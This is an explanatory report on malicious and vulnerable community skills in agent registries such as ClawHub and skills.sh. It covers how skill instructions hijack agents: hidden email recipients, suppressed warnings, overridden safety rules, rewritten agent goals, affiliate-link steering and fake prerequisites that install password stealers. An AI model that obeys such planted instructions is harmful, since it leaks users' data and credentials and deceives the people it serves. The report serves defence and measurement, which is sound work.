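# Security governance of open-source agent frameworks with community-contributed tools and skills

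## What are community tools and skills, and how do they reach an agent?

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to files, commands, accounts and other tools so that it can carry out tasks. For example, an agent can clear out a user's inbox rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot would. Many frameworks are open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. Some also let outsiders publish additions for other people's agents, and these additions work with whatever access the user has given the agent. Security governance here means the rules and habits a project uses to decide whose additions to accept and what to do when one turns out to be harmful.

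The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its user's own devices and takes requests through the user's existing messaging apps. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), its code repository had about 388,000 stars, 81,000 personal copies of the code (forks) and more than 80,000 recorded changes (commits), or roughly 280 changes a day since the project began. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. Users install additions from OpenClaw's own registry, a public catalogue called ClawHub.

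Other open-source frameworks include AutoGPT, Hermes Agent and goose. Goose appeared in early 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes it as "local-first", meaning that it runs mainly on the user's machine.

### Tools, skills, plugins and MCP servers

A tool is any function an agent can call, such as one that runs a command or sends an email. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for a tool, the framework carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then works out the next step.

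A skill is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. A tool gives the agent an ability, while a skill explains a procedure, such as how a company formats its invoices or which checks to run before releasing a program. Most skills are largely text, but estimates of how many contain scripts differ considerably. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in 10% of 67,453 ClawHub skills collected on 31 May 2026. Earlier in the year, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) had found scripts in 44% of ClawHub skills, compared with 12 to 16% on other platforms. An influx of text-only skills cannot explain the whole gap, because the later study also found fewer skills with code in total (about 6,800, compared with about 7,400). Either ClawHub removed many skills in between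 or the two teams counted different things.

Even without scripts, a skill can direct an agent to read a file or run a command. This takes only one line in SKILL.md, because the agent already has tools for both.

A plugin is an installable extension of the framework. A code plugin runs inside the framework's process, so it can access everything the framework's own code can. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection format that Anthropic released in November 2024. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

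These parts often come bundled. ClawHub's *RADAAR* page offers a plugin for managing social media accounts. The user installs it with one command, restarts part of OpenClaw and pastes in an API key (a password for programs). The agent then has 94 new tools for jobs such as scheduling a post or answering a message. The plugin forwards every call to an MCP server run by the publisher, who can change what the server does without users downloading anything.

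### One skill, from its author's folder to the model's context

Suppose an office manager writes a skill that turns rough notes into meeting minutes. She creates a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which opens with a short header. The standard format requires the header to include a name and a description. According to API Evangelist, four other fields are optional, including a licence and a list of allowed tools. Her description reads "Turns rough notes into formal minutes. Use when the user asks for a write-up of a meeting." Below the header, she explains in ordinary English how to separate decisions from discussion and where to save the result. She also adds a template in a subfolder.

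She then publishes the folder on ClawHub. In May 2026 OpenClaw described the registry as open by default, requiring only that a publisher's GitHub account be at least a week old. Koc and colleagues describe the automatic check that each skill goes through before it appears in the catalogue. Three scanners (programs that inspect a skill or plugin for signs of malice or weakness) examine the folder. Another program, ClawScan, weighs their findings together with evidence about the skill's origin and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. People at the registry set the rules, but in the May snapshot a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had produced 99.6% of the labels.

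Once the minutes skill passes, users can decide whether to install it. They can find it in the registry with `openclaw skills search` and install it with `openclaw skills install`, both described in OpenClaw's *ClawHub* documentation. Before installing, they can inspect the skill's files, version history, download count and scan results on its public page, but they don't have to. Running `openclaw skills update --all` updates every installed skill, so the user accepts whatever new versions the authors have published. Pinning an installation to one exact version of the code avoids this, but the user also misses fixes.

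Once the folder is on the user's machine, the agent loads only the skill's name and description into the model's context at startup. The context is the text that the model takes into account when it responds. Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (agentskills/agentskills)* calls this by its usual name, progressive disclosure. It lets a user keep dozens of skills without filling the context with instructions for tasks nobody has requested.

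On Thursday the user types "write up this morning's meeting". The model compares the request with the skill descriptions it has and loads the full SKILL.md of the one that matches. It opens the template only when the instructions refer to it. Once the file is loaded, the office manager's instructions are in the same context as the user's request, and the agent acts on both, using tools it already had to read the notes and save the minutes. The user chose the skill once, perhaps months earlier, but the agent decides when to use it, based on the author's description.

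Agents can also help choose skills. In July 2026, the most popular entry on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, was find-skills, which helps an agent look for more skills. *狂揽2.4万星标* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that it had 2.3 million installs.

### The other route: a pull request to the core

An outsider can also propose a change to the framework's core, the code that every user receives. The contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for a maintainer to review. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes to a project or publish its releases, and may accept, edit or refuse the proposal. An accepted change goes out in a later release. Users can put off updating, but they have no practical way to take the release without that change.

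OpenClaw's maintainers do a fair amount of the editing themselves. One of them, Josh Lehman, told GitHub that it was the first project where he had seen it become normal for maintainers to fix submissions. A good share of the first-time pull requests they accepted came from non-developers who had used an AI agent to write the change.

Contributors can publish to a registry without a maintainer's consent, so a skill may reach users without any human having reviewed it. A flaw in a skill affects only the people who installed it, while a flaw in the core affects everyone, though at least one maintainer has had the chance to stop it. Users choose code plugins from a registry, as they do skills, but the plugins run inside the framework's process, like the core.

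Many contributors on both routes are volunteers. Some offer security features, such as a scanner, a permission check or a sandbox (a closed-off space where a program can run without touching the rest of the machine). When the project adds such a feature to its core, every user relies on volunteer work for part of their protection.

### A shared format and several registries

The minutes skill would also work outside OpenClaw, in other products that support the Agent Skills format. Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code, its programming agent, launched them in October 2025, and published the format as an open standard that December. More than 70 agent platforms have since adopted it, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

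That announcement, of 22 October 2026, transferred the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation received the Agent Skills name and logo, the GitHub organisation and the agentskills.io domain. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag lead the maintainers, who are engineers at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere but take part as individuals. Nobody has to join the foundation to use the standard or contribute to it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) noted the same day that it also hosts the Model Context Protocol and goose.

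The transfer has changed little for security so far. The foundation took over a file format and the process for revising it, while the organisations that run the registries still control them and are responsible for checking what goes into them. Anthropic proposed a roadmap that includes versioned releases of the standard and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but the guidance was still only planned ten months after the standard came out.

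Registries differ in how much they control. Holzbauer and colleagues explain that ClawHub stores skills on its own servers. Skills.sh is closer to an index of folders in other people's GitHub repositories, and its install command takes a repository name. A third registry, SkillsDirectory, also links to skills hosted elsewhere but moderates submissions. An index has little control over the skills it lists. When Holzbauer's team tried to download the skills listed in the registries, 21,800 were no longer at the addresses given.

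### Growth, and who reads it all

| Date | Registry | Skills | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | an audit that Koc and colleagues cite |
| 9 March 2026 | ClawHub | 18,412 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 9 March 2026 | SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 9 March 2026 | skills.sh | 86,800 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 31 May 2026 | ClawHub | 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
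| By October 2026 | skills.sh | 1,000,000 | Vercel |

The first row is the number of skills that the security firm Koi Research examined in the audit that exposed a malware campaign on ClawHub. The May figure counts only the latest public version of each skill and comes from a project insider, Vincent Koc, who works for the OpenClaw Foundation. Even allowing for the different methods, ClawHub grew more than twentyfold in about four months.

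Anthropic's announcement puts the number of skills published so far at a million, with nearly 280 million installs. That figure counts only skills on skills.sh, as the foundation's vice president, Angie Jones, makes clear in *Agent Skills*, so it leaves out skills that appear only on other registries. It is also a poor guide to how many different skills people use. Quasa's *Agent Skills Reached 3.8 Million Files* (2026) reports that Destefanis and three co-authors searched public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found 3.8 million SKILL.md files, half of them exact copies of others. Vercel's own analysis of skills.sh, summarised by the API directory APIs.io in *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months, and publishes none* (2026), shows that nearly half of all skills had been installed exactly once, while the top 375 account for 62% of installs.

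This uneven distribution of installs makes human review somewhat more feasible. A few people could read 375 skills. To cover 94% of installs, they would have to read the top 1.2%, about 12,000 skills, and reread each one whenever its author changed it. The remaining 6% would still amount to some 17 million installs, spread over nearly a million skills that a registry's reviewers are unlikely to read.

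Reviewing skills takes time, and each new author brings more submissions but usually no new reviewer. Many more people can write a skill than can program, because a skill can be written in plain English. Andrew Qu of Vercel said in an interview with Anthropic, reported by TechInformed, that marketers and lawyers are among the most-downloaded authors on skills.sh. ClawHub added about 49,000 skills between 9 March and 31 May, or about 590 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them would take nearly 100 hours a day, which would require a dozen reviewers working full days, seven days a week. That estimate excludes new versions of existing skills.

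The core project has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that they faced thousands of pull requests and issues, and that some contributors had several hundred open at once because they used automated systems to search the project for things to fix. The maintainers now use AI tools to review submissions faster, but a person still has to judge whether a feature belongs in the project.

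Skills shared inside a company are easier to review because there are fewer of them. Jones says employees of the marketing firm Brainlabs submit skills through a shared workspace, where a person reviews them before they go out to colleagues' agents. Block's engineers share an internal collection of a few hundred skills, which is small enough for people to read. The size of the staff also limits the number of authors. A public registry has no such limit. ClawHub's one-week rule makes new publishers wait, but it does not cap the number of publishers or how much each of them uploads.

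## How can a contributed skill harm the person who installs it?

An agent acts with its user's permissions, and so does any program it starts. If the office manager's minutes skill contained a script that copied documents to a stranger's server, the computer would handle the copying like anything else the user had asked for. The author of a harmful skill can therefore do damage without breaking into the computer, as long as somebody installs the skill and the agent follows it.

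A skill can be dangerous even if its creator meant no harm. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), an early analysis by Google's malware-scanning service, distinguishes malicious skills, which are meant to harm the user, from vulnerable ones, which have weaknesses that somebody else could exploit. Vulnerable skills often come from people who generated code quickly and published it without thinking about security.

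### Code in the folder

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 4,287 suspicious skills from two registries other than ClawHub in isolated containers baited with fake passwords, and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was a calculator whose script opened a connection to the attacker's computer that let the attacker type commands on the user's machine (a reverse shell). Another was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines, less than 1% of the file, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

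A malicious script may also work as advertised. The security firm Koi (2026) found two skills for searching the prediction market Polymarket that appeared to work, with a backdoor hidden in hundreds of lines of functioning code. The backdoor opened during an ordinary search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

A malicious skill can keep running code after its task is over. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose setup script edited Claude Code's settings so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

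An attacker can also use a victim's stolen credentials to spread malicious skills to other people. Since July 2026, an attacker has been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills that install a Windows trojan. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the firm AIR Security found 487 public repositories still carrying the files on 26 November, after the original account was gone. Of these, 413 were forks, and 20 were real developers' repositories that the attacker had altered using a stolen GitHub token.

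### Instructions that redirect the agent

An attacker can also use written instructions alone, without a script. In Liu and colleagues' collection, the SKILL.md of one email skill contained instructions to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking permission or mentioning it in conversation. The user would see a normal message go out to the right people. Another skill, for the messaging service Slack, included an instruction not to use the agent's tool for asking the user questions.

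Liu and colleagues labelled 632 weaknesses in the 157 malicious skills they studied and found 84% of them in SKILL.md. Only a third of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent, so most of the harmful content in SKILL.md must have been of other kinds, such as commands to download a program or collect passwords. Attackers put this content in the text file because the agent would act on it there.

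Redirection can also be subtle. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that made the agent send its queries through the attacker's server. The attacker could read every request, including the user's portfolio identifiers and any session tokens, which can give access to an account without a password.

A malicious skill may keep causing harm after it is removed. Some agents keep a memory file that they reread in later sessions, and ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions planted there can survive indefinitely. Anyone cleaning up after such a skill therefore has to check the memory file too.

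### Installation steps that fetch other software

Many legitimate skills need another program to work, so users expect a "Prerequisites" section. Attackers exploit this by publishing a nearly empty skill whose prerequisite is malware hosted elsewhere. Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password found that a very popular OpenClaw skill, "Twitter", required a component that downloaded password-stealing malware for Macs, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*.

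Fake prerequisites are by far the most common method in one large collection of real cases. Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues gathered from ClawHub, 607 (86%) used one. Sometimes a person pastes the command that supposedly installs the prerequisite, and sometimes the agent runs it. The skill itself contains little for an antivirus program to detect, because the harm comes from following its instructions. None of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged one such skill, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool.

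### Too much access and careless handling of keys

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) uses the term permission inflation for a skill that requests access its advertised function doesn't need. The paper classes this as an attack, but well-meaning skill authors also request unnecessary access, and VirusTotal lists excessive permissions among the ordinary bad habits it found.

Suppose the minutes skill asks for access to the user's whole mailbox so that it can look up agendas. The office manager means no harm, but a stranger could send an email containing text written for the agent, and the skill could load it along with the agenda. This is prompt injection, text that makes an agent follow instructions its user did not give. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can post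 such text on a forum and wait for a legitimate skill to fetch it.

How much the stranger can do depends on the agent's extra access. The worst combination, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside (The Hacker News, 2026). Access to a mailbox gives an agent all three.

Skills can similarly expose passwords and keys. A skill that connects to an online service usually needs an API key. A careful author has the user keep it in a separate file or a credentials vault, but a careless one tells the agent to print the key or include it in a command. This puts the key in the model's context, where a later prompt injection may extract it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also found passwords or keys written directly into 34 ClawHub skills. Some were developers' own, published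 by accident. Attackers include them on purpose, for example to unlock an encrypted archive of malware.

The researchers' example of a risky but apparently honest skill comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Every few hours, without supervision, the agent handled its Moltbook key in plain text and checked the site for new instructions. Anyone who controlled the site could therefore have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users, by the researchers' figure. Later changes can also be deliberate attacks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes cloned skills to which attackers added credential-stealing code only after publication.

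### Why attackers combine instructions with code

In a report dated February 2026 and released more widely in May, Beurer-Kellner and his colleagues at the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and manually confirmed 76 as malicious. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The detector that identified the prompt injection flagged 2.6% of skills across ClawHub.

Malicious instructions and malicious code make up for each other's weaknesses. A script in a skill folder does nothing until somebody runs it, and an agent might balk at an unexplained command to fetch a program from an unknown address. The skill's instructions supply the explanation, which Guo and colleagues describe as presenting the reading of the user's credentials as "authentication setup" and the running of a stranger's program as starting a helper. Instructions can also keep the agent from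 warning the user. Once the code runs, it can do things that instructions alone cannot, such as recording keystrokes after the agent has finished.

The 91% figure needs some caution because Snyk's staff confirmed only skills that their own scanners had flagged, so the 76 could not include attacks the scanners missed. Guo and colleagues also reached what looks like the opposite result, with prompt injection nearly absent from their 703 skills and only 12 (1.7%) attacking the agent itself.

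Most of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection. Guo and colleagues classify a skill mainly by what it finally does, so one that persuades the agent to install malware counts as malware delivery. Yet elsewhere in the paper they illustrate prompt injection with a fake prerequisite. Together, the two studies suggest that deceptive text is very common in malicious skills and is usually used to get a program onto the machine.

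Liu and colleagues divide 157 malicious skills by strategy. They call 110 of them Data Thieves, which download and run outside code and typically look for passwords and keys to steal. Another 16 are Agent Hijackers, which override the agent's instructions or safety rules to control what it does. The email skill with the hidden recipient contains this kind of override. Eight skills combine outside code with an override, far fewer than expected by chance, and the remaining 23 use neither.

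A monitor that watches for suspicious programs will therefore catch many skills that steal but miss those that hijack the agent. However, much of the statistical gap between the two groups could reflect one attacker's habits. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from one template, imitating a different brand each time, and nearly all of these combined remote code with credential theft. Skills that steal also sometimes manipulate the agent. Milder steering, such as telling the agent to suppress warnings, was the second most common weakness in the whole collection.

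### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, which he did with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Of these skills, 341 were malicious, and 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The attackers disguised 111 skills as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, 28 as automatic updaters and 17 as Google Workspace tools. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

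Almost all of these malicious skills worked the same way. The skill's professional-looking page listed software the user had to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which many antivirus scanners cannot inspect. It contained a trojan that could record keystrokes and capture API keys, including those the agent used. Mac users got a command to paste into Terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

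Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents and SSH keys for logging in to servers. It also targets more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, which may explain the skills' disguises. Koi counted only skills, so its audit does not show how many people lost anything.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign used other methods. Two were the Polymarket tools with a backdoor. Three pushed a fake authentication program. The last, a supposed weather tool, sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address.

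Very few accounts were responsible for most of the damage. On 2 February, VirusTotal linked 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub user, whose Mac malware was the same file that Koi had analysed. By 16 February, Koi had raised its total count of malicious skills to 824, though this was a smaller share of the registry, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Some of the new malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

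The registry's first response was a report button. According to The Hacker News, a signed-in user could have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub would automatically hide a skill once more than three people had reported it. The one-week rule for publishers' accounts did not change. The button was quick to build, but it relied on users noticing a theft that the malware was designed to conceal. Four mistaken or dishonest reports could also hide a good skill. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, four skills whose names were on Koi's list were still available on 5 February.

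OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan the registry's skills. It also brought in an Australian security researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, as iTnews reported.

### Five skills that remained after scanning began

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for harmful skills that were getting past the checks between February and May 2026, when the main ones were VirusTotal and ClawScan. It found five that users could still download.

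Two of the skills closely resembled ClawHavoc. One account published them on 17 May as assistants for TradingView, a website for traders. Both used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install a Mac password stealer, though the server and the malware were new. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the server ClawHavoc had used, which was still active more than three months after Koi exposed it. The skill's author had added 22 megabytes of filler to the file because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

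The remaining two caused financial harm without installing malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering a financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, each with a link that earned the publisher a commission. The instructions in SKILL.md were to always use those links. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, without updating the skill.

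Commission links are an ordinary business when the customer knows about them, and the instruction was in plain Chinese in a file anyone could open. The case is still serious because a user asking an agent to compare banks would expect a comparison and have little reason to read the file first. Unit 42 had also seen the publisher's domain in earlier attacks.

The other skill, letssendit, recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Each agent paid money into the operator's digital wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them, and then launched it to the public. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand, which would let the operator sell at a profit and leave those buyers with the losses. The skill could therefore harm people who had never installed it. Unit 42 does not say how much anyone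 lost.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### What is new compared with packages and browser extensions

Much of this predates agent skills. Attackers have long published lookalike packages on npm and PyPI, the public catalogues of JavaScript and Python code. Guo and colleagues compared the malicious calculator skill with a malicious PyPI package and found functionally identical code, with only the attacker's address changed. An npm package also runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, so it too can access that user's files.

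A malicious package usually runs when a developer installs it or loads it into a program, but a malicious skill takes effect while the agent is working on a request, when reading files and running commands look like part of the task. The agent may also be logged in to the user's email, calendar and messaging apps, so an attacker can act through those accounts without stealing a password.

Writing a malicious skill also takes less expertise than writing a malicious browser extension. The extension's author has to program in JavaScript and use the browser's API, while an attack on an agent can be a paragraph of ordinary English. Liu and colleagues compare the effort to writing a phishing email. Agents treat SKILL.md as instructions to carry out, whereas package managers don't treat a package's documentation that way.

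Attacks on the agent's goals and identity have no real precedent in software packages. Guo and colleagues found a skill that rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that the agent would serve the attacker's project, collect other agents' instructions and spread the project to them.

Such cases are rare in the known samples, but the mix of attacks in a sample depends on how researchers search. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills examined in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, only 41% were harmful installers. Some of the others intercepted every message the user sent to the agent, and some registered the agent with a server that the attacker could use to control it.

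## How many contributed skills are malicious or unsafe?

Published estimates of the share of malicious or unsafe skills range from 0.16% to 46.8%, mostly because researchers counted different things. A scanner may flag a skill because it can delete files, but calling that skill malicious requires showing that its author meant harm. The researchers also studied different registries in different months, and most could not see skills that had already been removed.

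Four labels are easy to confuse: flagged, vulnerable, likely malicious and confirmed malicious. A flagged skill is one that a scanner has marked, whether or not anything is wrong with it. A skill is likely malicious if a reviewer or a program judges from its contents that the author meant harm, and confirmed malicious if someone has then checked that it deliberately does harm. The office manager's minutes skill is vulnerable because it requests access to the whole mailbox, but it is not malicious. A good scanner would still flag it.

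### Flagged and vulnerable skills

The largest figures come from the registries' own scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues, who gathered 238,180 different skills in March 2026, report that these scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Each registry used different scanners, so these rates don't reliably rank the registries by danger. When the team ran a single Cisco scanner on skills from two of the registries, it flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh, a much smaller difference. A reviewing program that the team built on GPT-5.3 found a wider gap, flagging 38.8% and 27.3%.

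The team then drew a random sample of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 program had flagged as serious, and compared 2,887 of them with the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That figure is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and it leaves out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare with. The test would probably miss a malicious skill hidden in a legitimate project, and attackers have already planted some in real developers' repositories. Two researchers also read 18 of the projects and judged them all benign, but even if 15% of the projects were malicious, a sample that small would give the same result about one time in twenty.

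The share of skills flagged by ClawHub's later labels depends heavily on whether "suspicious" skills are counted along with malicious ones. In the snapshot of 31 May 2026 that Koc and colleagues published, 61.9% of 67,453 skills were labelled clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. "Suspicious" means that the user should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label, a Roku controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer, had poorly disclosed channels through which someone could send it commands. Because the labels are automated, Koc and colleagues do not present these figures as estimates of how common malicious skills are.

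The usual estimate, that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and dead links. Their program combined code checks with language-model classifiers to look for 14 patterns. Some of these, such as hidden instructions, suggest an attack, while others, such as relying on another program without specifying which version, are ordinary carelessness. The researchers call all of them vulnerabilities and acknowledge that their program cannot reliably separate malice from negligence.

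The 26.1% figure is high because the definition is broad, not because of scanner mistakes. In a smaller sample that the team sorted by purpose, 67.4% of security-testing skills had at least one pattern, as expected of tools that contain attack commands by design. On hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If it did equally well on the whole sample, its false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be about 27%.

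### Likely and confirmed malicious skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues also found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of skills. A month later, a team that included several of the same people tested suspicious skills from the same two registries by running them. The February version of *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 98,380 skills. An automated search for suspicious code and instructions picked out 4,287 for the team to run, and 762 of those did something that warranted a closer look. The team counted a skill as malicious only if it showed both harmful behaviour, such as stealing passwords, and signs that its author intended the harm. The 157 skills that met this test were 0.16% of the total, less than a thirtieth of the 5.2% that a scanner had flagged in December.

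This count is strict, so it contains few false positives, but it is also a minimum. The team did not run the 94,093 skills that its first search had cleared. If one in 500 of those were malicious, that would add 188 and more than double the total. Each test run also lasted at most 60 seconds, so malware that waited longer to act could have gone undetected.

In Snyk's early February 2026 audit of 3,984 skills on ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one security issue in 36.8% of the skills and a critical one in 13.4%. They confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious. People often mix up these figures. Snyk (2026) then announced the work under a headline about 1,467 "malicious payloads", but 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, including badly handled passwords.

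The count of 76 is also a minimum, because Snyk's staff did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Koi's audit from the same week classified 12% of ClawHub skills as malicious. Snyk's scanner flagged a similar share, 10.9%, for suspicious downloads, the main method in the campaign Koi had found. Many of the flags that Snyk never reviewed were therefore probably correct.

A third audit of ClawHub, *ClawdPwned*, appeared at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. It assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of ten security risks for language-model applications and identified 49 as likely malicious, or 1.9%, the same share Snyk found. The match is weak confirmation because both audits name skills by the same two publishers, so they partly counted the same attackers, and Snyk's percentage would have been higher with more time. The audits also define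 malicious skills differently. One of the 49 in *ClawdPwned* helped users manipulate Reddit votes with multiple accounts, which hurts Reddit more than the person who installs the skill.

### Counts from later in 2026

In May, the software company JFrog reported 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) says the company scanned the skills in early 2026 and filtered out many false positives, but it doesn't give the number of skills scanned. The two registries together listed about 105,000 skills on 9 March. The 969 malicious skills would be a little under 1% of that total, though JFrog may have scanned more or fewer.

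The security company ESET ran the largest scan, which covered almost 900,000 skills between March and May and found over 25,000 suspicious and over 3,000 malicious ones (*Threat Report H1 2026*, 2026). At the start of that period, ESET had scanned 60,000 skills and blocked about 600, so the number of malicious skills grew fivefold while their share fell from 1% to about 0.3%. This doesn't show that skills became safer, since the later ones may have come from different sources. ESET also defines "malicious" more broadly than Liu, Chen and colleagues do. Its definition includes tools for authorised attack exercises, and ESET blocked one skill that only loaded the user's Google Gemini key to analyse video, because ESET worried that the author could later change the instructions and take the key.

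Legitimate security tools inflate other counts as well. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring skills and found mostly legitimate security tools. They may also have missed malicious skills, because they did not scan accompanying scripts, where malicious code often sits.

The most recent scan, *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), examined 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub between 28 July and 25 August. It ran all but three of them, whether or not they looked suspicious. A language model's scores classed 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious, 5.4% altogether. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offensive tools, which a registry might choose to allow. Labels near the threshold were unstable, and the verdict stayed the same in only 84%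 of 89 repeat scans.

Reviewers also read every file in 140 randomly chosen listings that the model had classified as benign, and found no threats. Given the sample size, up to about 2.1% of all listings classified as benign could still be threats, or about 125 more.

Pandey and colleagues say the similarity between their 5.4% and the earlier 5.2% only weakly supports both figures. The support may be even weaker, because both methods tend to flag security tools. Their result on unsafe skills is more useful. They rated 49% of listings as carrying a notable risk because of what the skill could do or how it was built. Among those with the greatest reach, four in five had a benign verdict.

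| Study | Sample and date | Method | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | Code checks and language-model classifiers | 26.1%; 5.2% high severity | Vulnerable in a broad sense, including malicious skills |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Automated search, test runs, manual review | 157 (0.16%) | Confirmed malicious; a minimum |
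| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, February 2026 | Scanner, then partial manual review | 36.8%; 13.4%; 76 (1.9%) | Any issue; critical issue; confirmed malicious |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills, early 2026 | Audit against a list of ten risks | 49 (1.9%) | Likely malicious |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills, March 2026 | Registries' own scan results | 46.8% ClawHub; 23.0% skills.sh; 6.0% SkillsDirectory | Flagged |
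| JFrog | Unstated number, early 2026 | Company research; few details | 969 | Malicious by JFrog's judgement; no rate |
| ESET | Almost 900,000 skills, March to May 2026 | Company scanners | Over 25,000 (2.8%); over 3,000 (0.3%) | Suspicious; blocked as malicious, including attack tools |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills, 31 May 2026 | ClawHub's automated review | 37.8%; 206 (0.3%) | Needs review; labelled malicious |
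| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 skills, published August 2026 | Scan of SKILL.md only | 1.75% | Flagged, often legitimate security tools |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings, July and August 2026 | Language-model review and test runs | 5.4%; 49% | Likely malicious or suspicious; notable risk |

### Deleted skills and prolific publishers

A researcher who downloads a registry's current contents misses whatever has been removed. Snyk avoided this by using a historical copy of ClawHub. Only 8 of the 76 malicious skills it confirmed were still available when it published, so a search of the live site that day would have missed the other 68. Liu, Wang and colleagues could not include 7,353 skills, 17.3% of their original collection, because the repositories no longer existed, and they warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them. After Liu, Chen and colleagues reported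 the 157 skills they had identified, 147 disappeared within 30 days. A low share of malicious skills in a live registry can therefore mean that few attackers published there or that their skills were removed quickly. Anyone who installed a malicious skill before its removal was still exposed.

A single busy publisher can also change the result. One publisher was behind 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and without it the malicious share would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. Snyk found more than 40 skills with the same pattern from one ClawHub user, and counted a malicious skill again each time it reappeared under a new name or account. An attacker with a script can double a registry's malicious count in an afternoon, and a moderator can halve it by banning one account, but neither change is much evidence about other publishers.

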